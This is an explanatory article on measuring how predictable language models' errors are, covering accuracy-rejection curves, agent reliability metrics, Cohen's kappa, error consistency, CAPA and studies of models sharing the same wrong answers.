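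An accuracy-rejection curve shows this for every tolerance at once. The assessor rejects questions in order of its forecasts, lowest first, and the curve plots the model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on all the questions and rises if the assessor rejects a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers. If every forecast is the same, the order is arbitrary and the curve stays flat on average. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, but its accuracy stays at zero however many questions the assessor rejects.

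Higher accuracy can compensate for worse forecasts on this curve, and vice versa. Suppose model A, which is right 90% of the time, is paired with an assessor that can't distinguish the questions A gets right from those it gets wrong. A second model is right only 80% of the time but has a perfect assessor. If the user tolerates 5% errors among accepted answers, A's assessor has to reject everything, because A's accuracy stays at 90% whichever questions are dropped. The second model's assessor needs to reject only 16% of questions, all of them errors. If the user tolerates 10% errors, A's assessor can accept every answer, while the second model's assessor still has to reject 11%. Which pair is better therefore depends on the error rate the user tolerates.

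Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrated the method by testing leading language models with simple baseline assessors. They argue that evaluations should report predictability alongside average performance. They deliberately combine the two because they want to maximize the range of questions on which a model can be trusted, and better assessors and better models both help widen that range.

The same choice makes the benchmark unsuitable for testing whether capable models are easier to predict. With the double-negative rule, rejecting 15% of questions brings the 0.9-accuracy target's error rate just below 5%. Rejecting every question with a double negative still leaves the 0.6-accuracy target with an error rate of 23%. The more accurate target does far better, although the assessor separates successes from failures equally well for both.

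Comparing assessors on a single target avoids the problem because the target's accuracy stays the same. *Generalized Correctness Models* reports such a comparison, measuring coverage, the share of answers that can be accepted with an error rate of at most 5%. A predictor trained on the records of eight models gave 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on one model's record.

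Researchers can also rescale the area under the error curve so that a perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0, whatever the agent's accuracy. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a guide to the metrics on a website that tracks the reliability of AI agents, defines such a score by comparing the area under an agent's curve with the areas for perfect and random orderings. But the researchers use the Brier score instead in their overall measure of predictability.

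### Twelve reliability metrics for AI agents

The website accompanies the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the broadest attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. It also uses 26 of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service.

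Each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. After each attempt it rated its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100, so the predictor in this study is also the target. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. From these runs they calculated four metrics of consistency, three of robustness, three of predictability and two of safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety.

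Rabanser and colleagues describe the twelve metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Their main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The agents' average confidence came closer to their actual success rates. On τ-bench they also became better at telling which tasks they had failed, but on GAIA they did not, and some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

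The claim of independence matters because the newer models are much more accurate. If a metric rises with accuracy, part of any improvement in it may only reflect higher accuracy. The claim can be checked with Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that lists each agent's scores over both benchmarks. The averages below group the agents by accuracy.

| Accuracy | Agents | Brier score | AUROC | Outcome consistency |
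|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 62–80% | 7 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

#### The Brier metric

The Brier score rises steeply with accuracy. If each agent had always forecast its own success rate, the scores would have followed a U-shape instead, but the weaker agents were badly overconfident. At most three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have with that constant forecast.

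Two agents on τ-bench show how much accuracy alone can affect the Brier score. The tracker's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give accuracies of 20.5% and 79.5%. Because a(1 − a) is the same for both, a constant forecast at each agent's own success rate would score 0.837 in either case. The agents' actual Brier scores were 0.380 and 0.844. An agent that reported 88% confidence after every attempt would score 0.38 at the first accuracy and 0.83 at the second. Higher accuracy could therefore produce nearly all of the difference without the agent getting any better at identifying its own errors.

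GPT-5.5's confidence ratings were better at separating its successes from its failures, with an AUROC of 0.720 against 0.411 for Claude 3 Haiku, which tended to be more confident when it had failed. Yet GPT-5.5's Brier skill score was only 0.04, so its ratings were barely more informative than its average success rate. Overconfidence at 20.5% accuracy is a fault, and the Brier score is right to penalise it. But an agent can reduce the penalty by succeeding more often while remaining just as confident.

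This affects the headline result because the Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability. Overall reliability rose by 0.185 between these two agents, and the Brier score accounts for 0.155 of that increase.

#### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures how consistently an agent either succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. If p is its success rate on a task, the task's score is (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

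If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the metric rises from 0.04 to 0.64. With only five attempts per task, the measured values would average 0.23 and 0.71, because small samples make outcomes look more uniform than they are. An agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)², the score it gets if its success rate is the same on every task. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. It is also high when accuracy is close to 0%, so an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails cannot look inconsistent on this metric.

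The grouped averages fit this pattern, since outcome consistency is lowest for agents that succeed about half the time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, and they suggest this is because low accuracy leads to consistent failure.

The appendix to their paper describes a normalisation that would avoid the problem, in which the metric divides by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy and so, according to the appendix, isolates inconsistency from capability. But the formula (2p − 1)² equals 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcomes on a task, so it divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy.

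Dividing a task's variance by the largest variance possible at its success rate p cannot work, because a task that an agent either passes or fails always has a variance of exactly p(1 − p). The ratio is then 1 for every task with mixed results. An early version of the paper had this problem and also used a slightly larger estimate of the variance, so with five attempts the ratio for these tasks was 1.25 and the consistency score was negative. The researchers set negative scores to zero, so the metric became the share of tasks on which all five attempts had the same outcome. They replaced the formula after four readers independently pointed out the mistake. Even the old version rose with accuracy, from 0.09 to 0.59 in the example above.

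A normalisation that does work uses the agent's accuracy over the whole benchmark, a. It measures how far the agent's consistency rises above its floor, as a share of the distance from the floor to 1. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the average within-task variance to a(1 − a). The table gives this value for three agents on τ-bench, with the third agent's figures taken from *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

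| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Floor | Share of the distance from floor to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.348 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.348 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.5 is the most consistent on the published metric, but GPT-5.2 comes first once the floor is removed. With only 26 tasks, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

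#### The authors' defence

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition and can be well calibrated by always expressing certainty. But they point out that current agents are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep making harder benchmarks. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. They also acknowledge that there are other ways to separate reliability from capability.

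The defence succeeds for agents of equal accuracy. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and 0.04 for one with a 60% chance of success on every task. This large and useful difference shows that the metric contains information beyond accuracy, but this doesn't show that the metric is independent of accuracy. A comparison between old and new models needs that independence because their accuracies differ so much.

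The paper's main conclusion still holds up fairly well. On τ-bench, where reliability improved most, the Brier score can rise with accuracy alone, so the underlying improvement is probably smaller than the published one. On GAIA, the floor on outcome consistency could in principle have hidden an improvement, because it is higher for an agent with 20% accuracy than for one with 75%. *Consistency on GAIA*, another page of the tracker, lists an agent with 20.0% accuracy and a consistency of 0.72, and one with 74.7% accuracy and a consistency of 0.64. After the same correction, they score 0.56 and 0.52. This roughly halves the weaker agent's lead, but the more accurate agent still shows no advantage.

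## Correcting agreement between models for their accuracy

If a second language model answers the same questions as the target model, each of its answers can count as a forecast of the target's answer, even though the second model makes no explicit forecasts. The raw prediction score is then the raw agreement between the models, which is the share of questions on which they give the same answer.

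Higher accuracy inflates this agreement even when the models' errors are unrelated. In Goel and colleagues' example, two models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are both right on 25%. Models also agree when they give the same wrong answer. If each question has four options and the models choose among the wrong ones at random, they agree on a third of the questions they both get wrong, which brings total agreement to 81.3% for the first pair and 33.3% for the second.

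Agreement can also vary less when accuracy is high. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares models with compressed copies of themselves, gives limits on the share of questions that both models get right. This share cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies or fall below their sum minus 1. Two models with 90% accuracy must therefore both be right on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make an error on the same one, while two models with 50% accuracy might never both be right on the same question.

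### Cohen's kappa

The usual correction for chance agreement comes from research on human raters. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed Cohen's kappa, or κ, for two people who sort the same items into categories. It has the same form as the normalised gain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did, but their choices were statistically independent. It equals the share of items the first rater gave a label times the share the second rater gave it, summed over all labels. A κ of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

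The correction can reduce a high agreement rate to a κ of zero. In *CAPRA* (2026), a study of automated feedback on software designs, two reviewers judged the tone of the feedback on ten reports. One passed nine and the other passed all ten, so they agreed on 90%. Chance agreement was also 0.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0), which makes κ zero. On criteria where both reviewers passed everything, chance agreement was 1 and κ was undefined.

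Cohen's kappa still depends on accuracy when researchers apply it directly to multiple-choice answers. As Goel and colleagues point out, the letters A to D have no fixed meaning, because a test's makers can put the options in any order. If they shuffle the options, a competent model picks each letter about a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is about 0.25 whatever the model's accuracy. Two 90% accurate models with unrelated errors agree on about 81.3% of questions, which gives a κ of (0.813 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.75, while two 50% accurate models with unrelated errors have a κ of 0.11.

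### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, applied κ to whether each answer was right or wrong. They called the result error consistency. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

observed overlap = share of questions that both get right or both get wrong

expected overlap = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

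The expected overlap is 0.82 for two models that are each 90% accurate and 0.50 for two that are each 50% accurate. If each pair overlaps on 92% of questions, the more accurate pair scores (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56 and the less accurate pair scores 0.84. If the models' errors are unrelated, both pairs score zero on average.

This correction lowers the score when nearly all answers are right, just as it did when nearly all the reviewers' verdicts were passes. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares the labels that two models gave to research papers, calls this a known paradox of κ. It also reports Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when raters agree on one label for nearly every item. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2m(1 − m), where m is the share of items given the first label, averaged over the raters. The two reviewers above would score 0.89 on AC1 instead of zero.

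AC1 would be a poor choice for comparing models because it brings back the effect of accuracy that error consistency is meant to remove. When applied to right and wrong answers, it gives a score of 0.78 to two models that are each 90% accurate and have unrelated errors, but zero if they are each 50% accurate.

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. Each image in one set combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and an answer was right if it named the shape. People had an average error consistency of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.068 with ResNet-50, a standard network. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, two networks with quite different designs, scored 0.711 with each other.

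Error consistency measures only whether models err on the same questions, not which wrong answers they give. Goel and colleagues object that two models that are always wrong, but in different ways, would get a perfect score of 1. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0 in this case, because the observed and expected overlap are both 1. But the objection holds for two models that get only the same single question right out of 1,000. They score exactly 1 even if their wrong answers to the other 999 all differ.

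### CAPA

Goel and colleagues' alternative, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement:

observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)

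This is how often the models would agree if each chose its answers at random according to its own probabilities.

For chance agreement, let c₁ and c₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct answer, and let k be the number of options. If every question has the same number of options,

chance agreement = c₁·c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that they give the same wrong answer. Dividing by k − 1 assumes that every wrong option is equally likely. The final step is the same as for κ:

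CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. The first model assigns the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second assigns it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is the first option for the first question and the second option for the second. Both models therefore choose the same answers, get one right and one wrong, and have an error consistency of 1. Under CAPA, their observed agreement is 0.61 and their chance agreement is 0.505, so their CAPA score is 0.21.

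If probabilities are unavailable, researchers can assign a probability of 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the others. The averages c₁ and c₂ then equal the models' accuracies. This version of CAPA is identical to error consistency when questions have two options. For questions without options, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of chance agreement, because two independent models would rarely write the same wrong answer.

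#### The effect of confidence

CAPA uses probabilities, so it depends on models' confidence as well as their answers. Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80% of four-option questions, always giving its choice a probability of 70% and dividing the rest equally among the other options. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is only 0.21. If it gave the same choices a probability of 95%, the score would be 0.76.

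Goel and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, since a model that samples its answers will often disagree with its own copy when it is uncertain. That is reasonable if the models do sample their answers. But if each model always gives its most likely answer, the copies agree on every question, and CAPA underestimates how well one predicts the other. A comparison of older and newer models should therefore include the version of CAPA without probabilities, or greater confidence could be mistaken for greater similarity. The calculations below use that version.

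### Does CAPA remove the effect of accuracy?

When two models answer independently and their wrong options are equally likely, the expected value of CAPA is zero regardless of their accuracy. For models that resemble each other, the score can still change with accuracy.

Suppose two models have the same accuracy, and let e be their error rate, q the share of questions that both get wrong, and s the share of these on which they give the same wrong answer. With four options, the formula becomes

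CAPA = [q(1 + s) − 4e²/3] / [2e − 4e²/3]

The table shows the results for two pairs of models, one in which each model is 90% accurate and one in which each is 60% accurate. In the first three rows, both models in a pair get exactly the same questions wrong. In the last three, their errors are independent, so the 90% models are both wrong on 1% of questions and the 60% models on 16%.

| Questions with errors | Same wrong answer when both err | Two 90% models | Two 60% models |
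|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | 60% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| The same for both | 33% (random choice) | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| The same for both | 0% | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Independent | 100% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Independent | 60% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Independent | 33% (random choice) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the models in each pair give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the more accurate pair has higher corrected agreement if the errors fall on the same questions and lower corrected agreement if they fall independently, so the bias can go in either direction. It is much smaller than the bias in raw agreement, which would be 96% for the more accurate pair and 84% for the other if the errors fall on the same questions.

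The table also shows that CAPA depends heavily on whether the models err on the same questions. Two 90% models that never give the same wrong answer score 0.46 if they err on the same questions. Two that always give the same wrong answer when both err score only 0.04 if their errors are independent. This is because a question that both models get wrong adds 1 to q(1 + s) if their answers differ and 2 if their answers match, so erring on the same question counts as much as agreeing on the wrong answer.

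*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) gives an example in which two raters answer six questions. Both are right on the first five, and they give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's kappa is 0.71, and CAPA, in its version for questions without options, is 0.45. As intended, the example shows that CAPA corrects better for high accuracy. But the raters never agree on a wrong answer, so the score is positive only because they are wrong on the same question.

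Models may get the same questions wrong simply because some questions are harder than others, and CAPA's calculation of chance agreement ignores this. A high CAPA is therefore weak evidence that one model's answers can be used to predict which wrong answer another will give. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rises with capability, but this could be because more capable models more often choose the same wrong answer or because they more often fail on the same questions.

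#### Controlling for accuracy as well

One of Goel and colleagues' own experiments shows why researchers should still control for accuracy when they use CAPA. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and CAPA. When Goel and colleagues held the judged models' accuracy constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Accurate models deserved higher scores and also tended to resemble the judges more, so part of the original correlation came from accuracy.

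A second experiment trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two models were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between improvement and CAPA. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35. In both experiments, similarity still mattered, but much less than the simple correlations suggested.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among questions that at least one of them gets wrong. It estimates chance agreement from the two models' error rates and from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match. This estimate accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, whereas CAPA treats them all as equally likely. The paper then applies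 the same final correction as κ.

If wrong answers match a third of the time by chance, the pairs in the table's first row score 0.59 and 0.56 on this measure. The pairs that err together but never give the same wrong answer score slightly below zero, instead of 0.46 and 0.32. The measure is therefore better suited to predicting wrong answers, although it still rises when models err on the same questions. In their study of 38 models on ten benchmarks, Tieman and Markou also controlled for each pair's average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two models.

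### When one model is perfect

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, describe several limits of error consistency, which they say also apply to CAPA. If both models are perfect, observed and expected overlap are both 1, so the score is 0/0. This is reasonable, since models that make no errors provide no evidence about whether their errors are similar.

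If only one model is perfect, the score is always zero, because the observed and expected overlap both equal the other model's accuracy. This helps separate predictability from accuracy. The predictor that copies the answer key gives the same answers as a perfect model, so it scores zero for every target that makes errors. Klein and colleagues consider the zero score counterintuitive, because a model with 99% accuracy seems more similar to a perfect one than a model with 50% accuracy does.

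CAPA can also compare the predictors of the invented models A and B, whose accuracies are 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose that whenever a predictor failed to predict the target's wrong answer, it forecast the correct answer instead. The forecasts for A then match the key on 95.3% of questions, and those for B on 70%. CAPA is 0.24 for A and 0.59 for B, and their gains over the key are −0.07 and 0.45. A's predictor does worse than copying the key, but its forecasts still match A more often than independent answers of the same accuracy would.

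### When accuracies differ

A difference in accuracy limits how high the score can be. If a₁ is the higher accuracy, the models can both be right on at most a₂ of the questions and both be wrong on at most 1 − a₁. The highest possible error consistency is then

maximum = 2a₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂)

For models with accuracies of 90% and 60%, this limit is 0.12 / 0.42 = 0.29. The two models reach it only if the weaker model also misses every question that the better model misses. CAPA's limit for the same pair is 0.33 on questions with four options. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly as high as possible for these two models but fairly low for two models with equal accuracy.

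Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a limit that depends only on the gap in accuracy, d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

If two models' accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, their corrected agreement can be at most 0.45, and it can reach that only if the accuracies are 65% and 35%. The limit is lower for pairs with the same gap but higher accuracies, such as 90% and 60%.

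Qian and colleagues reanalysed responses to line drawings, which people recognised far more accurately than the networks did. They conclude that the low error consistency between people and networks was at least partly due to this difference in accuracy. There was a similar gap on images with conflicting shapes and textures, where ResNet-50 named the shape on 18% of images and the ten people did so on 62% to 86%. With these accuracies, the average error consistency between ResNet-50 and the people could not have exceeded about 0.12, and the measured value of 0.068 was more than half of that. The network clearly performed differently from people, but the low error consistency adds little evidence of this beyond the difference in accuracy.

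The same limit affects comparisons with models that are more accurate than people. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising silhouettes. Of the 34 that were more accurate than people, only four were as consistent with people as people were with one another. They conclude that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties. But a model with 95% accuracy can score at most 0.27 for consistency with a person who is right 75% of the time, so some accurate models may have scored low because they made too few errors. This can't explain all of the difference, since several of the models that were less consistent were as accurate as those four.

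The simplest solution is to compare models with similar accuracies. Dividing each score by its maximum would also remove the limit, but it can make weak evidence look strong. If one model makes a single error and the other makes 400, their score reaches its maximum whenever the second model also gets that one item wrong.

### Kappa as a probability of copying

Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive way to read κ. Suppose that one model copies another's result with probability p on each question, and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. The two agree whenever the first model copies, and at the chance rate on the remaining questions:

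observed agreement = p + (1 − p) · chance agreement

Putting this into the formula for κ gives p. A κ of 0.5 therefore means that the two models agree as often as they would if one copied half of the other's results. Shared training data can have the same effect without any copying.

The same derivation works for CAPA if the model copies answers instead of results and, when it answers wrongly without copying, picks a wrong option at random. With p = 0.5, raw agreement is 91% for two 90% models and 71% for two 60% models, while CAPA is 0.5 for both. For this kind of similarity, CAPA removes the effect of accuracy completely. The scores in the earlier table varied with accuracy because those models were similar in a different way.

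Reading κ as p, the share of results copied, requires the two accuracies to be equal. Otherwise κ is p multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on which model does the copying. For example, the models with 90% and 60% accuracy could reach their maximum error consistency of 0.29 if the weaker model copied two thirds of the stronger model's results and was wrong on the rest. They could also reach it if the stronger model copied a quarter of the weaker model's results and was right on the rest, so the score alone doesn't show which model copied.

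The exception is when the model being copied is right on exactly half of the questions. The factor is then 1, and κ equals p whatever the other model's accuracy. For studies that compare several networks with people, Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images on which the people are right half the time.

### Uncertainty near perfect accuracy

Scores based on κ, like the gain over the key, are noisy when models make few errors. Two models that each get one of 1,000 questions wrong have an error consistency of 1 if they miss the same question and about zero if they miss different ones.

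Klein and colleagues measured this uncertainty by simulating pairs of models with a true error consistency of 0.5. Even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence intervals were about 0.2 wide, and wider for models close to 0% or 100% accuracy. With few questions and extreme accuracies, the estimates also tended to be too low, because one model made no errors in some samples, which makes the score zero.

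They then recalculated an influential comparison of people with 52 image-recognition networks. The main result held up, as people were still more consistent with one another than with any network. But each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the brain, any of the networks ranked second to tenth for error consistency could have been second.

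Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 questions and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. By a standard large-sample approximation, if two models have a true error consistency of 0.5 and answer 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 0.12 wide at 75% accuracy, 0.18 at 90% and 0.54 at 99%. Two models with 99% accuracy would need about 19,000 questions to match the precision that 1,000 give at 75%, so a harder test is usually more practical than a longer one for very accurate models.

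## Predicting which wrong answer a model gives

Error consistency ignores which wrong answers models give. CAPA takes them into account, but its score also depends on correct answers and on whether two models fail on the same questions. The hit rate on errors, w, covers only the questions the target model gets wrong, so a predictor that copies the answer key always scores zero. The hit rate still needs a baseline, because a predictor can match some wrong answers by chance.

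### The chance of matching a wrong answer

With k options, a random guess among the wrong answers matches the target model's wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1), which is one third for four options and one ninth for ten.

Unrelated models give the same wrong answer more often when one wrong option is especially attractive. Suppose that, among models that miss a four-option question, 70% choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the last. Two such models, answering independently, match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, compared with 0.33 if the three wrong options were equally likely. Someone who always predicts the most popular wrong option is right 70% of the time.

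A model can even favor a particular option when it isn't given the question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, removed the question and gave GPT-4o only lists of three possible answers, in random order. The model still strongly preferred some of them. In one case it kept choosing the wrong answer it had chosen more than 99% of the time when the question was included.

Whether to treat this attraction to tempting wrong options as chance depends on the purpose. A forecaster can use it, so 1/(k − 1) is a fair baseline for testing whether errors are predictable at all. But knowing which option is tempting requires information about the question, not about the model being predicted. To test whether a predictor has information about that particular model, or whether two models share unusual errors, researchers need to subtract the rate at which other models' wrong answers match.

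### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared wrong answers, used records from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions that both got wrong.

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
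| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Agreement from random choice | 0.127 | 0.333 |

The HuggingFace models are open, and many are adapted from the same base models. HELM, which Stanford University runs, also covers proprietary models. Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5% of HELM pairs agreed more often than random choice would predict. Most of the large gap between the average agreement rates comes from the number of answer options. As shares of the possible improvement over random choice, the averages are 0.34 for HuggingFace and 0.40 for HELM.

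Kim and colleagues then used regression to separate the effect of accuracy from those of other features. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Higher accuracy also raised agreement when these features and the models' sizes were held constant. For two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures, predicted agreement is 0.40, and it rises to 0.45 if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. On HELM, the same change raises predicted agreement from 0.60 to 0.74.

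The effect is larger on HELM than on HuggingFace, but the HELM regression has weaker controls. Companies often don't disclose the architecture of proprietary models, so the HELM regression controls only for the developer, and undisclosed links between models could account for part of the effect. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. The 60,726 pairs in the HuggingFace regression come from only 349 models, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

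### Why this agreement is not the hit rate on errors

An agreement of 0.60 doesn't mean that one model's answers would name 60% of the other's errors. The measure leaves out questions that only one of the models gets wrong, and a forecaster can't leave these out, because nobody knows in advance whether the target will err. When the second model answers a question correctly, its answer amounts to a forecast that the target will be right, and this forecast fails if the target is wrong. The hit rate is therefore a product:

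w = (share of the target's errors that the second model also gets wrong) × (agreement when both are wrong)

If the second model also misses half of the questions that the target misses, then w = 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30.

The appendix to Kim and colleagues' paper makes it possible to estimate the actual value. It repeats the regressions for agreement on questions that at least one model gets wrong, which averages about 0.24 on both leaderboards. Suppose that two models make E errors each, miss B of the same questions, and give the same wrong answer to S of these. Agreement when both are wrong is S/B, and agreement when at least one is wrong is S/(2E − B). The reciprocals of these rates add up to 2E/S, and w is S/E, so for two equally accurate models

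2/w = 1/(agreement when both are wrong) + 1/(agreement when at least one is wrong)

The table shows this formula applied to the regressions' predictions for two models from different developers. "Low" and "high" mean that both models' accuracy is one standard deviation below or above average.

| Leaderboard and accuracy | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement when at least one is wrong | Implied w |
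|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, low | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HuggingFace, average | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| HuggingFace, high | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| HELM, low | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| HELM, average | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| HELM, high | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

A typical model's answers would therefore match about a third of another model's wrong answers. On HuggingFace, w hardly changes with accuracy. More accurate models agree more often when both err, but a smaller fraction of their errors are on questions the other model also gets wrong, about 74% compared with 80% for less accurate models. On HELM, that fraction stays close to 60%, so w rises along with agreement.

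Even a w that stays flat as models improve is a sign that they are growing more similar. If models erred independently, the fraction of errors they shared would equal their error rate, so w would fall as they improved. On four-option questions, two independent models with 60% accuracy would have a w of 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.13, while two with 90% accuracy would have a w of 0.03.

When two models differ in accuracy, w depends on which one is the target. Suppose that a weak model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions and a strong one makes 100, all on questions that the weak model also misses, and that they give the same wrong answer 60 times. The weak model's answers match 60% of the strong model's wrong answers, but the strong model's answers match only 15% of the weak model's. The weak model is still a poor overall predictor of the strong one because it misses a third of the questions that the strong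 model gets right. Its raw prediction score is 0.66, compared with 0.90 for always predicting the correct answer.

### The trend across 130 models

Goel and colleagues tested whether models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases. They sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average CAPA with models in the same group from other developers. Differences in accuracy limit the score, and comparing models of similar accuracy avoids this. Excluding models from the same developer removes the most obvious similarities between related models.

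Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and within the subjects of each test. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Models with a different internal design, Mamba, did not seem to offer much more variety.

This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies share a source of data, so they are not fully independent. Goel and colleagues' trend could partly reflect models failing on the same questions, which also raises CAPA. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, which depends only on the content of the errors. This agreement also rises with accuracy, so the trend is unlikely to come entirely from which questions models miss.

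Better models may agree on wrong answers because they can rule out the absurd ones. Suppose that weak models choose at random among the three wrong options of a question, while strong models recognise two of these as wrong and sometimes choose the third. Agreement when both models are wrong then rises from one third to 1, even though the strong models share only the correct knowledge that those two options are wrong. CAPA and the baseline of 1/(k − 1) both treat wrong options as equally likely, so they count the whole increase as similarity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that more accurate models may favour wrong answers that are closer to correct.

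The reason for the agreement matters less to someone trying to predict errors. If strong models choose only one of the wrong options when they err, a predictor who can identify that option knows which wrong answer they will give. The trend is therefore fairly good evidence that, on multiple-choice tests, more accurate models' wrong answers are easier to predict, given that the model has erred. It is weaker evidence that these models share deeper flaws.

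### Questions that most models miss

Models often choose the same wrong answer on questions that all of them get wrong. In the 2024 study, Bradley examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 were wrong on 160 of the questions that had ten options. If they had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, and averaged around 60%. Someone who knew the most popular wrong answer to each question could therefore have predicted most of the models' wrong answers, although the models were widely split on some questions.

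The questions with the highest agreement were the least informative. At least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on seven questions, but six of those questions had either a mistaken answer key or more than one correct option.

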